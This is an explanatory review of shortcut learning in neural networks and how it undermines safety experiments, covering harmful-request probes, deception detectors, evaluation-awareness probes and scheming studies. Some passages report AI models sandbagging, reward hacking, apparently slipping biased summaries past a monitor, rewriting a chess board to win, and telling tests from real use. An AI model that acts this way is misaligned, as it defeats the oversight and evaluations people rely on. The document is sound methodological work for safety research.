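# Shortcut learning in deep networks and its lessons for safety experiments

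## What shortcut learning is and why networks do it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained neural network to solve a task using a rule that its designers did not intend and that works on data like the training data but fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard account in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They argued that many failures that different fields had studied under different names, such as dataset bias and covariate shift, are instances of one problem.

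Their main illustration is a toy experiment in which they trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the pictures by position rather than shape.

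The good score came from an in-distribution test, which uses new examples from the same source as the training data (papers write "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). The bad score came from an out-of-distribution ("o.o.d.") test, whose examples differ systematically from the training data. Most benchmarks are in-distribution tests. Their makers shuffle one dataset and split it into training and test sets, so any regularity in the data, intended or not, appears in both.

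Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into nested classes:

- All possible rules, including useless ones, such as answering "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel.
- Rules that fit the training data. Some of these fail on new pictures of the same sort, which is overfitting.
- Rules that also pass an in-distribution test. In the toy task at least three rules get this far: judging by shape, judging by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars.
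- The intended rule, here judging by shape, which keeps working when position and size change.

A shortcut is a rule that belongs to the third class but not to the fourth, so it passes the check that catches overfitting. Position, in this example, is a spurious feature, meaning a property of the input that goes with the label in the training data but isn't what the label is about. Nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the feature that matters, so the network could not infer the designers' intention from them.

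A network that has learned a shortcut still generalises, sometimes broadly, but in ways nobody intended. For example, image classifiers label certain abstract patterns "guitar" with high confidence.

### X-rays and rats

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems: Mount Sinai, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked each case by its hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861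 on the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images.

Geirhos and colleagues describe this as a model that learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. The evidence for that is indirect. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for over 99.9% of Mount Sinai and NIH images, which shows that the images contained the information. The claim that the pneumonia network used it is an inference from another experiment, in which Zech and colleagues held the overall rate of pneumonia constant and changed only how the cases were divided between the two systems. With a rate of 5% at each, a network scored 0.739 on new images from those systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. The Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 pneumonia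 cases. The rise from 0.739 to 0.899 is more reliable, and it occurred when the researchers strengthened the link between hospital and disease and changed nothing else.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, which was surprising because rats have crude colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for odour. The story illustrates the point well but has thin support, since it rests on a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins to one of them in the early 1990s, which Rawlins confirmed by email in 2019.

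### Why training settles on a shortcut

Networks learn shortcuts partly because of their training data. Most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can do well at finding cows by detecting grass, but it will then fail on a cow on a beach. Collecting more photographs of the same kind does not help much, because grazing cows do stand on grass.

The rest of the explanation is the training objective, which only requires a classifier to separate the classes in its training data. Any feature that does this is enough, and there is no further pressure to combine it with, say, the other features that distinguish cows. Some networks classify images by a single pixel and ignore everything else. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. An animal that has learned to expect food after a flash of light sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts food.

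When several features would suffice, what a network learns depends on its inductive bias, meaning everything besides the labels that makes it learn some rules more readily than others. Geirhos and colleagues trace this bias to four sources. The first is the architecture. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have learned the position rule for stars and moons. The second is the training data, which designers can alter to block a particular shortcut. The third is the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. Cross-entropy, the usual one for classification, tends to make a network stop learning once it has a simple predictor. The fourth is the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard choice, is biased towards simple functions, and a large learning rate favours simple patterns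 that many examples share.

The 2020 paper concludes from all this that networks "always learn the easiest possible solution to a problem". The claim is hard to test without an independent measure of ease. If the only sign that a solution was easy is that a network learned it, no experiment could prove the claim wrong.

### Predictivity and availability

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets in which they could set the two separately.

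Each example begins with a label y, either −1 or +1, and two hidden numbers: z₁, the core feature, and z₂, the potential shortcut. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on yμ, so its sign tends to match the label. Predictivity is the probability that it does, ρ = Pr(y = sign z), and it rises with μ. The network never receives the hidden numbers themselves. It receives a list of 100 values,

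x = α₁w₁z₁ + α₂w₂z₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions and the factors α₁ and α₂ set how much of the input each feature takes up. Raising α₂ makes the shortcut more available without making it any more informative. (The researchers also varied availability by burying a feature under layers of random nonlinear transformations.)

When features are correlated, even a statistically optimal classifier may use the shortcut, so Hermann and colleagues define shortcut bias as the network's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. They measure reliance on a grid of 900 test points over the two hidden numbers, comparing how closely a classifier's decisions follow the sign of z₂ with how closely they follow the sign of z₁.

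When both features predicted the label 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. They were still biased toward a shortcut that was right only 85% of the time when it was amplified 64-fold relative to a core feature that was right 90% of the time. The bias was stronger in deeper networks. It also appeared in images. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, had to judge by the colours of a circle and a square and relied too much on whichever shape was larger. In Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds against land and water backgrounds, the network's accuracy on birds in the wrong setting fell far more steeply than an optimal classifier's as the background became more predictive. Accuracy recovered when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, in images that differ mainly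 by texture, networks similarly relied on a few coarse, low-frequency cues although the many fine-grained ones predicted better.

In the experiments with artificial data, linear models were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to create a bias. Hermann and colleagues supported this with a proof for very wide two-layer networks, under several simplifying approximations. A linear network's sensitivity to a feature does not depend on the feature's availability. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product αμ. When two features are equally predictive, the output is therefore always more sensitive to the more available one.

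The same product has a factor for predictivity as well as one for availability, so a network will favor a core feature over a more available one if the core feature predicts the label sufficiently better. Networks therefore don't always favor the more available feature, though availability influences them more than is statistically justified.

### What theory added in 2026

The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a problem of compression, in which the network looks for the shortest description of the training labels. With N examples, a rule p costs

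L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) the average number of extra bits per label that its inaccuracy costs. When N is small, L dominates and a crude rule is cheapest. As N grows, the crude rule's errors add up until a more complex and more accurate rule pays for itself. The researchers tested this on coloured handwritten digits, with the task of telling low digits from high ones. Networks with little data relied on colour, and networks with more data relied on shape. Across many variants of the task, the dataset size at which the switch happened correlated at 0.976 with the size that the formula predicted.

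One could rescue the 2020 claim by letting "easiest" mean "lowest total under the formula", but then ease would depend on more than the feature itself. More data doesn't always prevent shortcut learning, either. In another version of the task, a watermark indicated which source an image came from and predicted the label better than shape did. With enough data, networks switched from shape to a complicated rule based on the watermarks, which fails on images from a new source. The formula also implies that adding training examples never increases the penalty on a simple shortcut that fits all of them.

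LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, traced how an easy feature crowds out a harder one. Their inputs are lists of d values, each −1 or +1. The label depends on whether the first two values differ (XOR), so neither value predicts it alone. The third value equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. In a two-layer ReLU network, the weights on the third value have a large head start and grow exponentially fast. The network soon classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, and those examples then contribute almost nothing to further learning, so growth of the XOR feature stalls.

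The proof covers the case where exceptions become vanishingly rare as d grows. Accuracy then tends to 100% on the examples that fit the shortcut and to zero on the exceptions, even with roughly enough data to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent. In simulations with more exceptions, the network later learned XOR in a separate group of neurons but kept the shortcut.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, saw the same order on coloured digits, with colour learned first and the digit later. They also found that smaller training batches reduced the bias. In their theory, training on all the data at once favours the shortcut, whereas training on small batches favours the core feature. This result relies on the strong assumption that separate subnetworks for the two features already exist. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that batch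 training can also favour the shortcut when the batches are large, so dividing the data into batches does not by itself prevent shortcut learning.

Recent work also weakens the contrast between linear and nonlinear networks. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that even a linear network learns a feature faster, and ends up giving it more weight, when most of the training examples carry it. This does not refute Hermann and colleagues, who varied how much of each input a feature occupies and counted only reliance beyond the optimum, whereas Lim and colleagues describe the best linear fit to lopsided data. But it does mean a simple architecture offers no protection when the dataset itself is lopsided. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training dynamics, raises a related doubt about the whole literature, suggesting that networks may really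 be biased towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, and that simple patterns may just happen to be the frequent ones.

A network can also learn a feature that doesn't affect its answers. In 2020 Shah and colleagues combined a handwritten digit and a photograph of a vehicle into one image, and either picture was enough to determine the label. Every network they trained relied on the digit alone, and swapping the photograph did not change its answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) applies a spectral analysis, which ranks a network's components by importance, to the same task and finds that networks generally do learn the feature in the photograph.

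### Four recommendations, and three places to look

Geirhos and colleagues end with four recommendations. Researchers should recognise shortcut learning as a common cause of many separate problems, including reward hacking, where a system earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward. They should be slow to credit a machine with an ability such as "object recognition" when a much simpler rule could explain the result. They should routinely test models out of distribution, because in-distribution tests cannot distinguish the intended rule from a shortcut. Finally, they should study what makes a solution easy to learn by separating the effects of architecture, data, loss function and optimiser.

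Safety researchers often study a model's internal activations as well as its answers. A common tool is the probe, a simple classifier they train on those activations to detect a property such as harmful input. A probe learns from examples, so it can learn a shortcut like any other classifier. A safety experiment can therefore contain a shortcut in the model under study, in the detector built on that model, or in the researcher's own test. The model might refuse dangerous requests only when they contain alarming words. A probe for harmful input might have learned to respond to a style of writing. In the test, all the harmful examples might be longer than the harmless ones, so that length alone is enough to pass.

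## Checking whether a shortcut could explain a good score

A good score on a safety test is evidence that a model learned the intended rule only if other rules would have scored worse. To check this, researchers can state the intended rule precisely enough to label cases with it, list other rules that fit the same data, and then run a baseline (a simple method for comparison) that cannot use the intended rule.

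### Stating the intended rule

Deception is much harder to label than the shape in a picture of a star or a moon. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss the problem for strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Testing a detector for this requires clearly deceptive and clearly honest examples, which they argue the field doesn't yet have.

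One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a belief about what the opponent will think. An experimenter can test for the difference by changing what the audience believes. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

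The same problem arises with language models. Researchers have fine-tuned a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The answers may well mislead Alice, but the model is probably just responding to the name as trained, without trying to influence what she believes. A detector that performs perfectly on this model may have learned only to recognise the name. Another model was trained to summarise loan applications, with rewards for favouring certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. It came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to get information past the monitor or just a habit of phrasing, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which.

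Role-play can also make a score misleading. MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent and the President asks whether anyone has breached a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured the President, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice between the lines of dialogue. MASK would count the answer as dishonest because it contradicts facts in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues suspect that the model was writing fiction. When they asked it who would be most likely to write such a prompt, it very often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer, which it seldom did for prompts from real users.

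A model may also say something false because it is following instructions. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, explains that a correct answer will help to build a bioweapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then said in the same reply that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which suggests it was not trying to deceive the user.

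Finally, researchers often label a statement a lie because the model asserted the opposite in another conversation, but a prompt can change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to that identity under ordinary questioning. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and after a MASK scenario the model almost always identified as Gemini again when asked to stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues infer that the first prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

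Researchers could instead take their labels from the model's written reasoning, where a stated plan to deceive is hard to misread. But every deceptive example would then contain talk of deceiving, so a detector that had only learned to spot such talk would score perfectly and would miss any deception that the model did not write down. Looking for known falsehoods instead of deception makes examples easier to collect, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues put more weight on counterfactual tests like the one with the sceptical owner, and on settings where a model's actions can contradict its words.

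### Listing rival rules

Once the intended rule is stated, the next step is to ask what else distinguishes the two groups of examples. Common candidates are length, format, vocabulary and source dataset. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied probes that detect malicious requests to a language model, where all four could matter.

They followed the usual method, taking at most 500 malicious requests from one public dataset and at most 500 harmless ones from another, and running them through a model. They recorded the last layer's activations at the last token (a word or part of a word) and trained a support vector machine, a standard simple classifier, to separate the two groups. With this method the source predicts the label perfectly, whereas in the pneumonia study the hospital predicted it only roughly. A probe can therefore use any difference in style between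 the two datasets to separate them. For example, if the malicious set consists of instructions and the harmless set is NaturalQuestions, the probe can succeed by telling instructions from questions.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell two datasets apart to reveal systematic differences between them. Here that classifier would be the malicious-request detector itself, so it would be more informative to run the check on two harmless datasets. A classifier that can tell those apart has identified which dataset a request came from without relying on harmfulness.

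The probes were more than 98% accurate on in-distribution tests. Wang and colleagues then trained probes on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, together with one of two malicious datasets, and tested them on three datasets the probes had not seen. They describe the result as a drop of 15 to 99 percentage points, but accuracy fell by only 4.2 to 20.8 points on Dolly, the harmless dataset, compared with 56.2 to 99.4 points on HarmBench and AdvBench, the malicious ones. The probes were classifying most unfamiliar requests as harmless, whatever their content.

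A badly placed threshold probably doesn't fully explain that pattern. A probe might rank requests correctly but have its threshold set too high. At any threshold, though, a useful detector flags a larger share of malicious requests than of harmless ones, and one probe on Gemma-3-27b flagged 20.8% of the harmless Dolly requests and 16.5% of the malicious HarmBench requests. Other probes did better. One on Qwen2.5-14B flagged 16% of Dolly requests and 43.4% of AdvBench requests, so it had learned something that generalized, but not enough to be very useful.

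The collapse shows that these probes had not learned a general rule for harmfulness, but it doesn't show what they had learned instead.

### Running a baseline that cannot use the intended rule

Wang and colleagues' baseline was Naive Bayes, a method that counts words. It estimates from the training data how often each word w occurs in malicious and in harmless requests. For a new request in which w appears c(w) times, it computes

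log P(class) + Σ c(w) · log P(w | class)

for each class and picks the higher total. It has no access to the language model and ignores the order of the words, except that some versions count pairs or triples of neighbouring words. On the in-distribution tests its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100%, and for most pairs of datasets it was above 95%.

A score in the high nineties on these tests therefore does not require understanding what a sentence means. A second result from Wang and colleagues also supports this, although they present it as a check on their choice of layer. Probes on the first layer, where a model has done little more than look up the words, scored between 94.2% and 97.9%.

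Naive Bayes does use some information about harm, because a word like "bomb" is evidence about what a request is for. But it does not model how words combine, so it cannot determine that killing a Python process is harmless.

A strong baseline also doesn't prove that the probe uses the same cues. If a probe is right on 99% of a test and word counting on 95%, both must be right on at least 94% of the cases, even if they rely on different cues. Agreement on an easy test is therefore almost no evidence of shared cues. To learn more, a researcher needs cases where the cues point to different answers. Running Naive Bayes on the unseen datasets would also have helped show whether it failed on the same requests as the probes, but Wang and colleagues report its accuracy only in distribution.

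A probe's score is more informative when a baseline falls well short of it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses the word-count control to test a different kind of probe, one that predicts when a safety classifier has made a mistake. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probe caught between 29.1% and 80.6% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed. A classifier using only surface features of the text caught between 6.6% and 55.8%, and was at least 21.6 points behind the probe in every combination. Those surface features therefore can't account for the probe's whole score, though a more capable model given the same text might come closer.

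The right baseline depends on the claim. For a probe meant to detect lying, an obvious baseline is to ask the model whether it lied. *Telling FIBS* (2026) asks a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and measures how much more probable the model finds the reply that admits a lie than the reply that denies one. A probe that detects lies no better than this measure adds nothing to a direct question. The paper also runs its probes twice on each conversation, once with "Yes." and once with "No." filled in as the model's reply, and takes the difference between the two scores. This cancels anything that the conversation's topic or length adds equally to both scores.

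### Harmless requests in the same sentence frames

Wang and colleagues separated the cues by having GPT-4o rewrite the malicious requests to remove the harm but keep the grammar and length the same. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe that had learned to detect harm should classify the rewritten requests as harmless.

The probes wrongly flagged most of the rewritten requests, which were harmless. The share ranged from 63% to 92% across models and datasets. The paper reports these results as accuracy, which here is the share of requests that a probe correctly passed. For example, an accuracy of 24.4% for Gemma-3-4b on the rewritten AdvBench means that the probe wrongly flagged about three quarters of the requests. (One of the paper's captions states that the probes "maintain high accuracy" on the rewritten requests, but the reported accuracies are low.)

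GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to change their sentence patterns while keeping their meaning. The table shows the false alarms from probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set.

| Model | Source of the requests | Harmless, same sentence frame: wrongly flagged | Harmless, paraphrased: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | AdvBench | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-3-4b | HarmBench | 75.5% | 9.5% |
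| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The paper's strongest evidence comes from the rewritten requests, which show that a probe can flag a request that has no harmful meaning, provided that GPT-4o really did remove the harm. GPT-4o was also told to use harmless words that sound like the originals. This produced some strange phrases, and a probe might react to the strangeness.

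The paraphrases are weak evidence because the probes classified most unfamiliar text as benign, including most of the malicious requests in datasets they had not seen. They might have done the same with almost anything that no longer resembled their malicious training examples. The missing control is a set of *harmful* requests paraphrased in the same way. If the probes classified those as benign too, the sentence frame would explain nearly all of the result, but if they flagged them, the probes would have to be responding at least partly to meaning.

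Vocabulary also affected the probes. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, which are harmless but contain alarming words (for example, how to kill a Python process).

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe. The models classified at least 96.5% of the requests correctly in each of two malicious datasets, and nearly all of them in two harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to extract that knowledge. This may be true, but they asked only about ordinary benchmark requests, which word counting can mostly sort, and not about the rewritten ones. The models, like the probes, may therefore have relied on surface wording.

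### Better probes in Gemini

Wang and colleagues go further and call superficial pattern-learning "inherent to the probing paradigm" because it persisted across layers and classifier types. But they trained every probe on one malicious dataset and one harmless one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) also found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that probes failed when the inputs changed, but they reduced the failures considerably by redesigning the probes and varying the training data.

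One set of probes detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. It missed 13.69% of attacks in short prompts and 99.13% in very long ones, where a malicious request sat among whole repositories of code. A short malicious prompt is malicious nearly all the way through, so checking whether the average token looks harmful gives the same answer as checking whether any part of the prompt is harmful. In a prompt of n tokens, a harmful passage of k tokens gets only k/n of the weight in the average, which is almost nothing when the prompt is near a million tokens.

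Kramár and colleagues instead selected a probe for further experiments that computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3.03% of the long-context attacks although it was trained only on shorter prompts. More varied training data also worked. A probe with a learned weighting over all tokens missed 87.88% of those attacks when trained only on shorter prompts and 1.34% after training on long prompts, but training on long prompts required 22 times the resources.

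They also trained on "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers carried out the 2017 Equifax breach. A probe that detected only security vocabulary would flag most of these. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of new hard negatives, so it must use more than the topic.

This work informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. It is evidence against the claim that probes are bound to fail, but it doesn't show that the probes have learned the intended rule. The selected probe still missed 26.25% of attacks spread over several conversation turns, and 42.46% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the same requests, missed 13.51% and 20.65%, but used far more compute. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend using the probe for clear cases and passing uncertain ones to a language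 model. With the best settings, the combination needed the language model for fewer than one request in ten and made fewer errors than either alone.

### Morgan's Canon and its limits

According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed in 1894 that nobody should explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would account for it. This principle became known as Morgan's Canon. Morgan's own dog could open a gate by lifting the latch, but it had first done so by accident and then learned to repeat the movement, which it could do without understanding latches. Geirhos and colleagues adapted the principle for machine learning, proposing that nobody should credit a model with a higher ability if shortcut learning would explain its performance.

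Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, apply similar reasoning to research on scheming, an AI system's covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee named Nim could form sentences, but he found from recordings of the sessions that the trainers were unknowingly prompting the right signs. Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange, and a rival rule, to keep signing until the food arrived, was enough to explain it.

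Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in studies of AI. In one study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. Instruction-following is enough to explain that result. For studies in which a model wavers between its assigned goal and a conflicting one, they propose a control with a harmless cover story. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver just as much. They stress that they are not dismissing the risk, and they accept some of the evidence, such as the finding that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a strong engine.

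How much a study needs such a control depends on what it claims. An estimate of how often a model would scheme is not very informative without one, because a prompt can produce nearly any behaviour on request. The control matters less when a study only aims to refute the claim that a model always follows its rules, since one clear violation is enough to do that.

The philosopher Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, objects that the Canon guards only against crediting animals with too much, though for much of the twentieth century researchers credited them with too little. He uses the term "armchair denialism" for rejecting a capacity just because a simpler explanation is conceivable. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees tell each other where food is, and throughout that time there was a simpler explanation, that bees just follow the scent of those returning. Fitzpatrick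 proposes accepting an explanation only when the evidence favours it over its rivals, whether or not they are simpler. By that standard, the success of Naive Bayes does not settle what Wang and colleagues' probes had learned, and the case against the probes has to rest on the rewritten requests.

A poor test can also hide a real ability. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how gibbons ignored tools laid on the ground and seemed unable to use them. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When the experimenters hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons used them readily.

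In safety work, missing a real capacity can do far more harm than guarding against an imaginary one. If it does twenty times as much harm, precautions are worthwhile once the probability that the capacity is real passes 1 in 21, or about 5%. A researcher can therefore doubt that a model can sabotage its overseers and still have good reason to guard against sabotage. In other decisions, false alarms do more harm than misses. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because they wanted their probe almost never to flag normal use.

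## Designing a test that separates the intended rule from the shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. The test data must differ clearly from the training data, whether or not people can see the difference. The task must have a well-defined intended answer, which rules out, for example, asking a classifier trained on photographs to label white noise. Most current models should struggle with the test.

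The third condition is there because most conceivable tests are uninteresting and researchers have limited time. It also means that tests go out of date. The Winograd Schema Challenge, a benchmark of common-sense reasoning, was designed to avoid the shortcuts that the open-ended Turing test allows. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers re-examined it and found more shortcuts than its designers had foreseen.

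If researchers keep a test because models fail it, the test shows that the failure exists but not how common it is. ImageNet-A, one of the benchmarks that Geirhos and colleagues recommend, consists of natural photographs that several leading classifiers consistently get wrong. Because the selection leaves out the photographs they get right, a low score doesn't show how often the same classifiers would fail on ordinary photographs. A new classifier can also score higher than the old ones just by making different mistakes. If researchers discard every test that models pass, they lose the best evidence that a model has learned the intended rule, which is a pass on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

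Models can fail a hard test for reasons unrelated to the suspected shortcut. The ObjectNet benchmark addresses this with controls that let researchers separate the effects of background, rotation and viewpoint. For diagnosing a shortcut, having a test on which the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers matters more than having a hard test.

### A crossed design for evaluation awareness

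A crossed design varies the property of interest and the suspected shortcut independently, so that every combination occurs. Devbunova (2026) used one in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* to study evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use. If a model has this ability and behaves better when tested, its safety scores will be too optimistic.

Much of the evidence for evaluation awareness comes from probes that separate benchmark questions from users' chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as a question with four lettered options, and chat messages don't. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the layout. To find out, Devbunova assembled four sets of prompts:

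- Evaluation, benchmark format: questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic.
- Evaluation, casual format: the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark of reasoning about conversations.
- Deployment, casual format: the first messages of real conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats.
- Deployment, benchmark format: ShareGPT messages that another model, DeepSeek-V3, had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

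The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chat messages. Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bins by length and drew as many chat messages as there were questions in each bin, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind. Length therefore can't explain the contrast the standard probe was trained on. Devbunova did not match the other two sets for length, and the rewritten messages are slightly longer and the MuTual lines shorter.

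The rewrites also needed checking because DeepSeek-V3 sometimes filled in an answer, which real benchmark questions don't contain. The standard probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed these answers, and 94–95% afterwards. Another set of rewrites gave the messages an academic tone but left them in free form. The probe classified almost none of these as evaluation, so it was responding to layout rather than formal language.

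All the probes were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's last-token activations. The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and chat messages, and the paired probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from layer 24. Other layers gave similar results.

| Probe | Evaluation, benchmark | Evaluation, casual | Deployment, casual | Deployment, benchmark |
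|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

In the evaluation cells these shares are also the probe's accuracy, and in the deployment cells its accuracy is 100% minus the share. Mean accuracy over the four cells is therefore

standard: (98.8 + 0 + 100 + 5.5) / 4 ≈ 51%

paired: (98.5 + 100 + 100 + 92.8) / 4 ≈ 98%.

The standard probe scored about 50%, the same as chance, because it was almost always right where format and context agreed and almost always wrong where they didn't. Changing the format from casual to benchmark raised the share it classified as evaluation by about 97 percentage points, while changing the context from deployment to evaluation raised it by about 2, with each effect averaged over the other factor. For the paired probe, the effects were about 3 points for format and 96 for context.

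### Did the paired probe learn the context?

The design doesn't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the paired probe learned the underlying concept. The test was in-distribution, because the probe was trained on 80% of the pooled prompts and tested on the remaining 20%. Each cell also has its own source, so a probe could reach 98% by learning to associate MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual with evaluation, and ShareGPT and DeepSeek's rewrites with deployment. The malicious-request probes of the previous section could have relied on the same kind of shortcut, with two sources instead of six.

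The perfect score on MuTual makes this explanation more likely. Devbunova describes the MuTual set as a proxy, since an opening line of dialogue may give no sign that it belongs to a test. If so, the standard probe's 0% in that cell is hardly a mistake, and the paired probe's 100% suggests that it detected the dataset. The deployment prompts in benchmark format have a similar weakness, because DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all of them and none of the real benchmark questions. Signs of machine rewriting would therefore be enough to tell the two apart.

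In a small out-of-distribution test in the appendix, Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, and neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. Researchers wrote these prompts to test models, so a probe that recognises evaluations might be expected to catch some, but a malicious user could type the same words. The right answer depends on whether "evaluation" refers to where a prompt came from or to what a reader could infer from it. Until that is decided, the test fails the second condition of Geirhos and colleagues.

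A better test of the paired probe would hold out whole sources, for example by training the probe on MMLU and testing it on a benchmark left out of training. It would also have the same model rewrite prompts in all four cells, including benchmark questions turned into casual messages, so that rewriting no longer predicted the label.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, reused the four sets in a study that asked 37 open models to judge whether a prompt came from an evaluation. On ordinary chat transcripts the best model had an AUC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people. On the crossed prompts the best score was 0.622, and several models that had done well on transcripts fell to chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 0.644 to 0.491, and Gemma2-9B-Instruct from 0.676 to 0.508. Both recognised benchmark questions as evaluation, but they also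 labelled nearly all the chat messages in benchmark format as evaluation. The models' own judgements therefore relied on format much as the standard probe did, although the doubtful MuTual labels affect these scores too.

Nayan and colleagues nevertheless argue that the models' activations represent the context independently of format. Their main evidence is a probe trained on Gemma2-9B-Instruct's activations for questions about whether the model is under its developers' oversight. When they altered the prompts, the model's own accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, but the probe's AUC stayed at 0.98 or above. But these alterations added fixed text to the prompts, such as an instruction to reply in a certain format, so any earlier differences between the two groups of questions remained. A simpler probe, based on the difference between the groups' average activations, stayed near chance.

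The crossed prompts are a harder test, and probes did much worse on them. Nayan and colleagues trained probes on other data for ten Gemma models and ran the probes on the four sets. The best layer of each model had an AUC between 0.63 and 0.75, and the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. These results give little support to a figure like 98%, though the experiment was not a replication of the paired probe, which had been trained on all four sets.

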